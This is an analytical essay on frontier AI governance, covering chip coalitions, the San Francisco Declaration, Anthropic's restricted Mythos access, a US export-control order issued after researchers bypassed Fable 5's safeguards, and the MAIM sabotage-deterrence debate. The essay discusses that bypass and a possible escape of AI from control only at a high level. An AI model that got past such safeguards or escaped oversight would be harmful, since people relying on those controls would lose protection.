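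That is a good defence of the coalition's safety rules for its own companies, but it does little to justify denying chips to countries that had no say. The coalition also gives inspectors no access to China.

Ryan's nuclear precedent is also less inclusive than he suggests, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts five states and nuclear exporters have their own club. But the treaty gave inspectors a legal right to enter Iraq and Iran, which would never have qualified for a coalition of democracies.

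### Whose interests would it serve?

In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui argue that the June essay serves Anthropic's business as well as the public. Anthropic already spends heavily on safety testing, so compulsory tests would cost it little extra but burden start-ups and universities. A reputation for safety would also help the company sell shares to the public. They add that Amodei's proposals fit American strategy closely, and note that he would ban fully autonomous weapons only at home.

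Their point about universities is weak, because Amodei would require tests only for models trained with more than a threshold amount of computing power. Few universities could afford to train such a model unless legislators set the threshold very low. The chip restrictions create a clearer conflict of interest, because Chinese developers compete with Anthropic and the coalition would deprive them of chips, which they need most.

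In Anthropic's defence, it is asking for a law that could block its own products. Yao and Guo also acknowledge that closeness to Washington can hurt a company. The June order came shortly after the essay and led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for customers everywhere. A company that cared only about sales would probably have kept further from national security policy.

This does not refute Amodei's argument, but it is a good reason not to let Anthropic judge its competitors. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei wants to influence the pace of a race his company is winning. Amodei would leave the decisions to governments and outside evaluators, but those governments would still get part of their evidence from the companies, which are the ones that detect Chinese developers copying their models. The Fudan researchers work in China, which also has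 a stake in the outcome. An acceptable judge would need evidence that both sides could examine.

### Would it make China more dangerous?

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article in the left-wing American magazine Current Affairs, objects that the January version of Amodei's entente risks creating a security dilemma. In a security dilemma, one country takes steps to defend itself, a rival mistakes them for preparations to attack and arms in response, and the first country then feels its fears were justified. The article compares the plan to the alliances that turned a local conflict into the First World War.

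The magazine also challenges using democracy as the dividing line. Autocracy concerns how a government treats its own people, whereas other countries need to know whether it will attack them. On that measure the magazine considers the United States more dangerous than China, citing its many wars and its seizure of Venezuela's president. A reader can accept the distinction, which Luban also relied on, and still dispute that ranking.

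Supporters of the coalition can answer that China is arming anyway. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already uses commercial AI models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. If democracies held back, they would be weaker, and China might not hold back too. A large lead could also discourage an attack, while a close race might tempt either side to take risks.

This answer works best once the lead exists. While the lead is still growing, a government that expects to be helpless in two years has a reason to act now, as Japan's leaders did after the United States cut off their oil in 1941. The coalition could reduce the danger by offering China terms it might accept, such as more chips in return for safety tests and an end to attacks on other countries' power grids. The Chinese Communist Party would probably see a demand to end AI-powered repression as asking it to give up power.

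### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

When the State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025, it said it aimed to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could exploit that reliance to pressure a country. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, American officials said at the time that they did not mean to isolate any one country. Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed the founding declaration with the United States.

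On 15 November 2026, those six signed the San Francisco Declaration with India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today reprinted the full text with the official announcement. According to a footnote, "super intelligence" (SI) means artificial intelligence for some participants.

The declaration covers critical infrastructure and sensitive technologies. Critical infrastructure includes the ports, energy systems and networks that AI supply chains depend on. Sensitive technologies include goods, software and knowledge that could give "hostile actors" a real military or intelligence edge, or "undue economic leverage" over the signatories.

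The text does not define "hostile actors", name China or say who decides which actors are hostile. It refers to cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies", so each government can presumably decide for itself. Their judgments may differ widely. Israel bombed Qatar's capital in September 2025 in an attempt to kill Hamas leaders, and both countries have now signed the promise of vigilance. The phrase "undue economic leverage" also extends the idea of a threat well beyond weapons. A government could apply it to a foreign company that simply sold better or cheaper products.

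#### What the signatories promised

The declaration imposes no specific legal duties. The signatories "declare our common understanding" and resolve to set up working groups, of which the State Department has proposed five. Compared with Amodei's plan, the text is thin:

| Amodei's coalition | The San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|
| Share chips and machines, and deny them to adversaries | Protect sensitive technologies together, with no duty to supply or refuse anyone |
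| Coordinate safety rules for AI models | No rules, but a proposed working group on "SI security and resilience" |
| Share AI's benefits | General support for "mutually beneficial access" and a proposed group on adoption |
| Defend each other | No such commitment |
| Reject AI-powered repression | Not mentioned |
| Cooperate on job losses | Not mentioned |

Funding is also uncertain. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and raises questions about who will finance and monitor them.

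Companies in the ten countries are therefore still bound by national laws, above all American export controls. Signing did not exempt a country from these controls, as Singapore's high-risk classification showed.

#### Why these ten?

Pax Silica's membership makes more sense as a list of useful partners than of democracies. Freedom House rated Qatar and the United Arab Emirates "not free" in 2025. Both have cheap energy and plenty of money for data centres, which are good reasons to include them in a supply chain. Amodei would also admit countries that are not democracies, but only if they met standards against repression. The Pax Silica declaration contains no such standards.

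Two of the most important suppliers, Taiwan and the Netherlands, did not sign. Taiwan makes nearly all the best AI chips, and the Netherlands is the home of ASML. TRT Haber's *ABD ve 9 ülke, yapay zekada tedarik zinciri ve altyapı güvenliği için*, a Turkish news report, nevertheless lists the Netherlands as a participant in Pax Silica. So the ten signatories alone could not withhold everything a chipmaker needs.

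The signatories' stated reason for joining is safer supplies. In the text, they call for fewer "excessive dependencies" and a wider choice of trusted suppliers, and Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026) likewise mentions less dependence on foreign supply chains. China's ban on mineral exports to the United States showed that such dependence is a real risk. But a country that replaces Chinese suppliers with American ones still depends on a foreign government, and the US government has also cut off customers.

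#### Objections from Beijing and beyond

China objected the next day. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called AI a shared asset of humanity and said there should be "no drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings" (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The charge of exclusiveness is fair, since the text gives outsiders no way to apply or object. Her objection to ideological lines applies much more to Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies than to Pax Silica, which includes two Gulf monarchies.

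*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argued that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and drive customers away from the signatories' own companies. It also denied that a few countries could set the limits of AI governance for everyone. China has used its own mineral exports as leverage, which weakens its complaint about blocked supply chains. The same complaint is stronger when it comes from countries that have not blocked anyone's supplies.

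Governments in the Global South have reacted differently. India signed, which gives it a place in the working groups. Kumari, writing in an Indian newspaper in September, feared that countries outside the contest between the US and China would lose influence over the rules. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested around the time of the signing against a planned Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. The hub would give the country a place in the supply chain, but many Filipinos evidently do not think that justifies the land it would take.

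## Who may use the most capable models: company choices and the US order of June 2026

Amodei's coalition and the San Francisco Declaration both leave open who may use a particular AI model. The company that built the model decides first, because it can refuse any customer. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its strongest model only to chosen partners. In June the US government overruled Anthropic's choice of customers, and for two weeks no customer in any country could use the company's two newest models.

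### Anthropic picks its partners

In April, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a software's makers don't yet know about. Anthropic wanted defenders to find such flaws before attackers did, so it gave the model to organisations that look after important software, through Project Glasswing.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software that runs much of the internet. Anthropic also gave more than forty other organisations access to the model, Claude Mythos Preview, and offered up to $100 million of free use. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), priority went to companies critical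 to the internet and to maintainers of open-source software that affects hundreds of millions of people. AWS staff contacted organisations already on the access list for its cloud service instead of inviting applications.

Outsiders also benefited. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. A hospital in Nairobi that runs Linux gets the repairs free once it installs the update, but it gets no help with software written only for that hospital. Repairs can also help attackers, who compare the new code with the old to find the flaw, so an organisation that updates slowly may be in more danger until it installs them.

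The choice of partners also had commercial effects. All eleven were American, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had invested in Anthropic. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and most of their competitors had no access to the model. The partners do make or protect critical software, so their selection doesn't prove favouritism. But Anthropic gave those it left out no way to appeal.

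On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, after working with its partners and the US government for several weeks. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the Financial Times, lists France, Germany, India, Japan and ten other countries, and describes them as friendly to the United States. The list, which may be incomplete, includes no African or Latin American countries.

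### Bans by ownership and access in tiers

Anthropic refuses Chinese customers. Since September 2025 it has also refused any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in a country where it does not sell. This rule bars a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary from using Claude, but not a Chinese engineer who works for a German carmaker. Anthropic's reasons are that Chinese law can force companies to share data with the intelligence services, and that such companies could train their own models on Claude's answers.

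This test depends on who controls the customer, which is more closely tied to the feared harm than an employee's nationality is. It has the same weakness as the US rule on chip buyers with Chinese parent companies, because it excludes harmless companies along with dangerous ones. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in some of these refusals, as it does in the chip controls it supports.

OpenAI restricts particular abilities instead. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model the company rated "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the full capabilities.

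Anthropic now does much the same by offering one underlying model in two versions. Fable has strong safeguards that block dangerous requests, and Mythos has fewer. By mid-November 2026, security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. This is fairer than inviting people from a private list, but nationality may still have counted. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026), an unofficial guide, describes access to the previous version, Mythos 5.1, as limited to American organisations in September.

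The few users allowed access to the most capable model do not keep their advantage for long. On two of Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests, its general-purpose model Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored higher than Mythos 5.1 (67.6% against 61.7% on one, and 81.3% against 78.3% on the other). Anthropic therefore cannot restrict a capability just by holding back one model. It also needs reliable safeguards on the models it sells to everyone else, and the dispute in June was about whether it had them.

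### Eighteen days in June

The main events were these:

- 2 June: President Trump issues an executive order for a voluntary scheme, under which developers can show the government a frontier model up to 30 days before release.
- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards beforehand.
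- 12 June: The government has learned that Amazon researchers found a way past one of those safeguards. At 5:21 on Friday afternoon Anthropic receives a letter from the Commerce Department. It now needs a licence before any foreigner uses either model, including its own foreign employees. It has no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switches both models off for everybody.
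- 16 June: Bloomberg publishes the letter, which had been confidential.
- 23 June: Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asks a federal court to cancel the order.
- 26 June: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lets a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), this restored access for about 100 organisations. Fable 5 stays off.
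- 30 June: Lutnick ends the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returns the next day.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about the hours before the letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. According to CEPA (the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank), Anthropic says officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details and never genuinely asked it to cooperate. Both accounts could be partly true, because officials may have considered a request with a 90-minute deadline a fair chance, while Anthropic took it as a threat.

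Anthropic made promises to get its models back. In the 30 June letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models and future ones. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access for testing, a share of its computing power for government research, and advance copies of its reports on attackers.

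These promises cover much more than the reported flaw. The government gained a say in Anthropic's later releases without asking Congress for a law. Even after the licence requirement ended, Anthropic was still "coordinating" with officials on when the remaining Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could have Mythos 5.

### The legal tools

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, in which its export-control agency, BIS, privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, whereas export rules are normally published and companies can often comment before they take effect. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

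Such a letter involves fewer officials than an ordinary licence decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that BIS did not need formal approval from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy to send one. He confirmed that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). One department could therefore close a model to the whole world, although four would ordinarily have been involved in allowing even a single foreign customer to use it again.

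Lutnick's letter relied on a section of the 2018 export control law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about goods that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that worries about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. But the firm knows of no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule against every foreign person in the world.

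#### Deemed exports

Part of the order applied inside the United States, through a doctrine called the "deemed export". If a company reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. For example, if a Californian chip company hires a French engineer on a work visa, showing her controlled designs counts as exporting them to France, and the company may need a licence before she can start. Citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreigners under this doctrine.

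The doctrine covers the *release* of technology, and it is doubtful that a chatbot's answer releases any. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user gets a reply to a question but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. Three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, also put remote access to software outside export law, and Mayer Brown notes that they were still on the agency's website at the end of June.

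There are at least three ways the government could defend the order:

1. **Answers can leak the model.** Rivals can train their own models on its replies, which engineers call distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of this. But Harvard Law Review compares it with finished computer programs, which an expert can slowly work back into source code. The deemed-export rule leaves finished programs out all the same.
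2. **Some answers are technology in their own right.** The rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes some of a model's output. The theory fits the danger best, but the letter named two whole models and no kinds of answer.
3. **The weights are technology.** Few lawyers would dispute this. However, the weights stay on the company's servers when customers use the model, so a control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign staff and hardly anyone else.

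The order's legal basis was therefore weak for ordinary users and stronger for employees who handled the weights. Legion LegalTech sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the order a week later, which probably left the court with little reason to rule.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked Lutnick for an explanation on 18 June. Their twelve questions included whether the department had followed the public notice process in the 2018 law, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

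### Two accounts of the evidence

David Sacks, until recently the White House's adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said the reported bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated it. He also said officials turned to export law only after Anthropic refused their request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

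Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company distinguishes a narrow bypass, which gets one kind of answer out of a model, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. No tester had found a universal bypass for Fable 5. Anthropic expects somebody eventually will, because it doubts any developer can make a model fully resistant. It argues that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new model.

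Anthropic later repeated Amazon's tests on other models. Three less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same. If these results are right, hackers could immediately get from other models whatever the order took away.

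Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, but they have some outside support. Anthropic gave the research paper behind the dispute to Katie Moussouris, a well-known security expert, and she concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. When Kessler was asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a flaw, but this finding is awkward for the government, which had shut the model down because of its safeguards.

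The government released no technical evidence of its own, which is partly why the public record favours Anthropic. Secret evidence might lead to a different conclusion.

Amazon, the accuser, invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and competes with it in AI. The shutdown helped Amazon as a competitor but put its investment at risk. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, and insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

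#### Was the order reasonable?

Anthropic was a poor judge of its own case because it had just filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation near a trillion dollars, and so had a strong financial reason to call the problem minor. In April it had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5 behind a set of safeguards, so officials had good reason to take seriously a report that the safeguards could be bypassed. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought a company that calls its product a munition in every press release should expect a government to believe it.

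The pressure also led Anthropic to train a new classifier, a small AI system that detects dangerous requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often than before. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic would have done this without the order, since the two sides disagree about whether it had refused.

None of this explains why the officials could not put their evidence in writing. They could have acted on Friday and sent Anthropic the technical details on Monday, along with a date when the order would lapse unless they renewed it. The order would have taken effect just as quickly, and the company could have responded to the evidence.

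The government's earlier dispute with Anthropic made the lack of reasons for the June order worse. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities.

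Two weeks later, however, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. This suggests that officials were worried about the technology as well as annoyed with one company. But OpenAI received a request before releasing its model, whereas Anthropic received an order three days after releasing its own.

A common standard would make such differences easier to judge. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which would score a bypass on four points:

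- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

On Anthropic's figures, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion. But that criterion is flawed, because if each new model only has to be no worse than what is already on sale, the accepted level of danger can rise with every release without anyone deciding that it should. The companies writing the standard would also be subject to it.

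### Why nationality?

Export law is about foreign countries and foreign persons, so it gave the Commerce Department no way to keep Americans from using Fable 5. The department reached for the fastest power it had, and the category of "foreigner" came with it. Four invented users show how poorly this category matched the danger:

| User | Could the user have Fable 5 under the order? |
|---|---|
| A criminal hacker in Ohio with US citizenship | Yes |
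| A Chinese citizen with permanent residence in California | Yes |
| A security engineer at a British hospital | No |
| A Canadian on a work visa who builds safeguards at Anthropic | No |

There is a case for restricting access by nationality. The hackers governments fear most work for foreign states, and American police can arrest a suspect in Ohio but not an officer in Beijing. The rule in Lutnick's letter reflects this, since it concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries. The department could have limited the order to those countries, although a foreign spy using a borrowed American account would have evaded either version.

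Sorting people by nationality was also impractical. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a customer's software may send requests to a model automatically, on behalf of whoever is using it. A bank in Chicago with three Indian contractors would have had to find every program that called Fable 5 and block the contractors from each one. Anthropic could not do this for all its customers on a Friday evening. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* calls the result "tantamount to a blanket ban". A restriction by location and ownership, like the one Anthropic already applied to China, would probably have been much quicker to put in place.

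The order could have delayed the repair the government wanted. Rozenshtein warned that a ban on foreign employees might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. The AI critic Gary Marcus expected a longer-term loss, because Chinese-born researchers at American companies might decide to return to China.

By 26 June the department had partly stopped using nationality to decide who could have access. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the department's second letter exempted foreign employees of the trusted partners and of Anthropic. A French engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 again at an approved American power company, but not at a power company in Lyon. The department was now judging organisations, which makes more sense because an employer can supervise its staff and answer for them. But Anthropic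 describes the first organisations to regain access as American, so companies in allied countries were still excluded, however well they supervised their staff.

The order also fitted badly with other American policy. Since January the government had been willing to license sales of fairly advanced Nvidia chips to China. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the same administration, said he had no words for a government that favoured those sales but wanted to ban Britain from using the best American models.

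### How other governments reacted

Britain asked for an exception and learned there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Its AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards, but this did not get Britain an exception.

The European Commission was cautious in public. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". He also called the safety problem a shared one that no single country or company could keep to itself. The Commission then had to negotiate with the White House to regain access to a product that European customers had been buying from a private company.

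The Next Web lists NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the bodies that lost access under Project Glasswing. The article also says ENISA was still negotiating for access a few days earlier, so it is unclear whether the agency already had it. Either way, people who defend European networks could not use the best available model for finding flaws in them.

At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, President Macron of France tried to negotiate a solution, leading talks on deploying the most advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The department used the same phrase nine days later, but its first approved group consisted of American organisations. Amodei met Trump at the summit, and Trump later said he no longer saw Anthropic as a national security threat. This was good news for the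 company but less reassuring for other governments, because a personal meeting seemed to have helped where a formal request from an ally had not.

Politicians who agree on little else responded to the US order by calling for European "AI sovereignty". AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists Gabriel Attal (the presidential candidate of Macron's party), the French nationalist Jordan Bardella and the Dutch anti-immigration leader Geert Wilders among them. French leaders wanted faster support for Mistral, the only European company with a serious claim to build frontier models.

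Independence would be slow and expensive, though. European experts disagreed about what to do next. The Decoder says Europe is short of large data centres and electricity, and its developers have fallen far behind. For several years a European hospital or ministry will probably have to choose between an American model that Washington can switch off and a weaker one that it can't. CEPA adds that many Chinese models have fewer safeguards than Fable 5 and will probably match it within months, and no American order can withdraw them. Customers who want a model that Washington can't cut off might therefore end up with a less safe one.

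This reaction works against another of the administration's aims, which is to get other countries to build on American chips, models and cloud services. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, thinks the order damaged that effort. The interruption lasted only eighteen days, but foreign buyers now know it could happen again.

### What has replaced the order

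The scheme of 2 June remained the government's official framework, but it was voluntary only in form, because companies that did not follow it faced the threat of restrictions on their models. In July Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the scheme.

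OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It called this a short-term step and said such a process should not become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Sam Altman, its chief executive, accepted the need for extensive safety testing but disliked the idea of the government picking his customers. Officials can test whether a model is dangerous without deciding to allow it for an American bank but not a Canadian one.

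The BIS rule of November 2026 raises the same legal question about remote use, but it covers the chips that Chinese companies rent and does not settle who may query a finished model.

Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly route under existing law. BIS could work out which technical features make a model dangerous and publish them as a threshold, in a category that export law already reserves for new technologies. The same threshold would apply to Anthropic, OpenAI and every other developer, and they could check their models against it before release. Officials would still have to revise it every few months as models improved. Because the threshold would cover only models, officials could also still favour their friends when deciding which foreign customers get a licence.

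## Threatening to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project

Washington can refuse to sell chips to China or to let foreigners use American models, but neither measure stops a rival that has its own chips and developers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that if one great power tried to build superintelligence alone and dominate the others, its rivals would take the harsher step of disabling the project before it was finished. They named this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War expectation that a nuclear attack would bring a devastating reply. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares AI training data.

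Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers can already sabotage each other's AI projects fairly easily, because frontier training needs huge data centres that are hard to hide. They advise governments to preserve this vulnerability, tell each other what they will not tolerate, and respond in stages, from spying through covert sabotage and cyberattack to military strikes on data centres. A state should expect sabotage "if any rival believes" that its project poses an unacceptable risk. Every rival with the means to sabotage a project therefore judges for itself whether the risk is acceptable.

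### The argument in three premises

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a version of the argument that is easier to test. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), assumes that the United States leads and China makes the threats, though he notes that the roles could be reversed. He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

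1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence and nobody else has anything comparable (about 70%).
2. China therefore attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months (about 60%).
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

The first premise depends on the size of the gap between the two countries. A one-week lead means little unless AI can take over AI research and quickly make that lead overwhelming. Even then, China would have its nuclear weapons. Delaney doubts that an early superintelligence could disable all of them, and a few dozen surviving warheads might deter an attack. He also reports that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might not see the danger in time.

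The main reason to believe the second premise is that China could not rely on American promises, because nothing could hold the United States to them once it had overwhelming power. But China might fear retaliation, or expect to stay close behind by stealing the model's weights. Governments already carry out cyberattacks on each other, but a missile strike on a company's data centre would break with current practice.

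As for the third, most American voters would presumably rather avoid a nuclear war than dominate the world. China would probably also agree to slow its own development, making a deal easier for Washington to accept. But American leaders might refuse to look weak, or might think China was bluffing, since many of its "final warnings" have come to little.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The probabilities are one researcher's judgement. Lowering all three by ten points would reduce the result to 15%, and raising them by ten points would increase it to 39%.

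The calculation also leaves out the case in which deterrence works best. If Washington held back because it expected sabotage, China would never need to attack. The second premise, which requires attacks that cause a delay, would then be false even though the threat had succeeded.

### Great powers and everyone else

Great powers are meant to use sabotage to restrain one another. A second part of the strategy, nonproliferation, applies to terrorists and other "rogue actors". The great powers would keep dangerous AI from them by controlling chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. The powers' interests largely coincide on this, because a virus that a terrorist designed with AI could kill people in both China and the United States.

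Threatening sabotage is less one-sided than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because a great power's own project is a target if it goes too far. But great powers could keep developing AI below that point, and Hendrycks and colleagues want them to compete.

It is much less clear who decides which group a country belongs to. The strategy sets up no court or council to sort states, so in practice a government would count as a great power if it could credibly threaten someone else's data centres. India has nuclear weapons but no leading AI developer. North Korea has skilled state hackers, and many governments would call it a rogue state. If it learned how to disable an American training run, Washington would have to take its beliefs into account. Brazil, which threatens nobody, would have no comparable influence. The scheme therefore rewards countries for acquiring the means to do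 damage, because those means would give them influence.

Smaller states could still use AI and buy chips from suppliers willing to sell, but they would have no say over a danger they share. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that even a country's allies would have good reason for alarm if it let AI systems design their successors, because the result might be uncontrollable. Denmark would have as much to fear from this as China but could hardly threaten to sabotage an American company.

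A small state might also suffer from an attack aimed at another country. Suppose an American company trained its most powerful model at a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. China might prefer to strike there rather than on American soil, and the Emirates would bear much of the damage.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate. A country can own thousands of warheads for decades without provoking an attack, and its rivals have to respond only if it launches them. The threat in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is preventive in the strict sense, because states threaten to act before any attack. Someone therefore has to decide when a rival's project has become intolerable.

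Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven things that make nuclear deterrence stable and find that MAIM lacks or may lack all of them:

| Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is an unmistakable line | AI improves gradually, with no equivalent event |
| The victim can see the attack coming | Rivals may hide a project or misjudge what it can do |
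| The victim knows who attacked | An AI-enabled attack may be hard to trace |
| Enough weapons survive to hit back | Nobody knows whether the means to respond would survive |
| Hitting back almost certainly works | Developers may rebuild or move their work elsewhere |
| Warheads don't launch themselves | An advanced AI system might escape control |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think in these terms yet |

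Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong standard for judging MAIM. They argue that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because rivals disable a project when they see a threat, or on attribution, because fear of sabotage can deter a developer who would never learn who the saboteur was. They compare it instead to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

The point about retaliation is fair, but the one about attribution conflicts with another part of their argument. They want early, limited sabotage to communicate a rival's growing concern. But a developer whose training run fails for no apparent reason may blame its own engineers and start again. If it suspects sabotage but blames the wrong country, the sabotage could start a war with a government that had no part in it. The comparison with Iran is also less reassuring than they suggest, since inspectors lost track of its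 enriched uranium.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Neither superpower could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, so neither gained much by attacking early, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being able to strike first.

### Can rivals see what they are judging?

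In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons why governments might misjudge each other's projects.

- Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it had needed far less computing power than they expected.
- A breakthrough could come faster than an intelligence service can collect and check its evidence.
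- At least a dozen American developers work on frontier models, some of them at several sites, so there is a great deal to watch.
- The spying can itself cause a crisis, because an agent who checks how far a rival has got can also steal its methods.

Either kind of mistake could be disastrous. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. If China made a real breakthrough in secret, Washington might do nothing until it was too late. Each government would know that the other faced the same uncertainty, so either might attack first to avoid being attacked.

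Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, with or without MAIM. Frightened governments would spy on each other and might attack on poor evidence, and MAIM at least recommends inspections and regular talks. They also stress that AI projects are exposed today, because data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground and most companies' security is lax.

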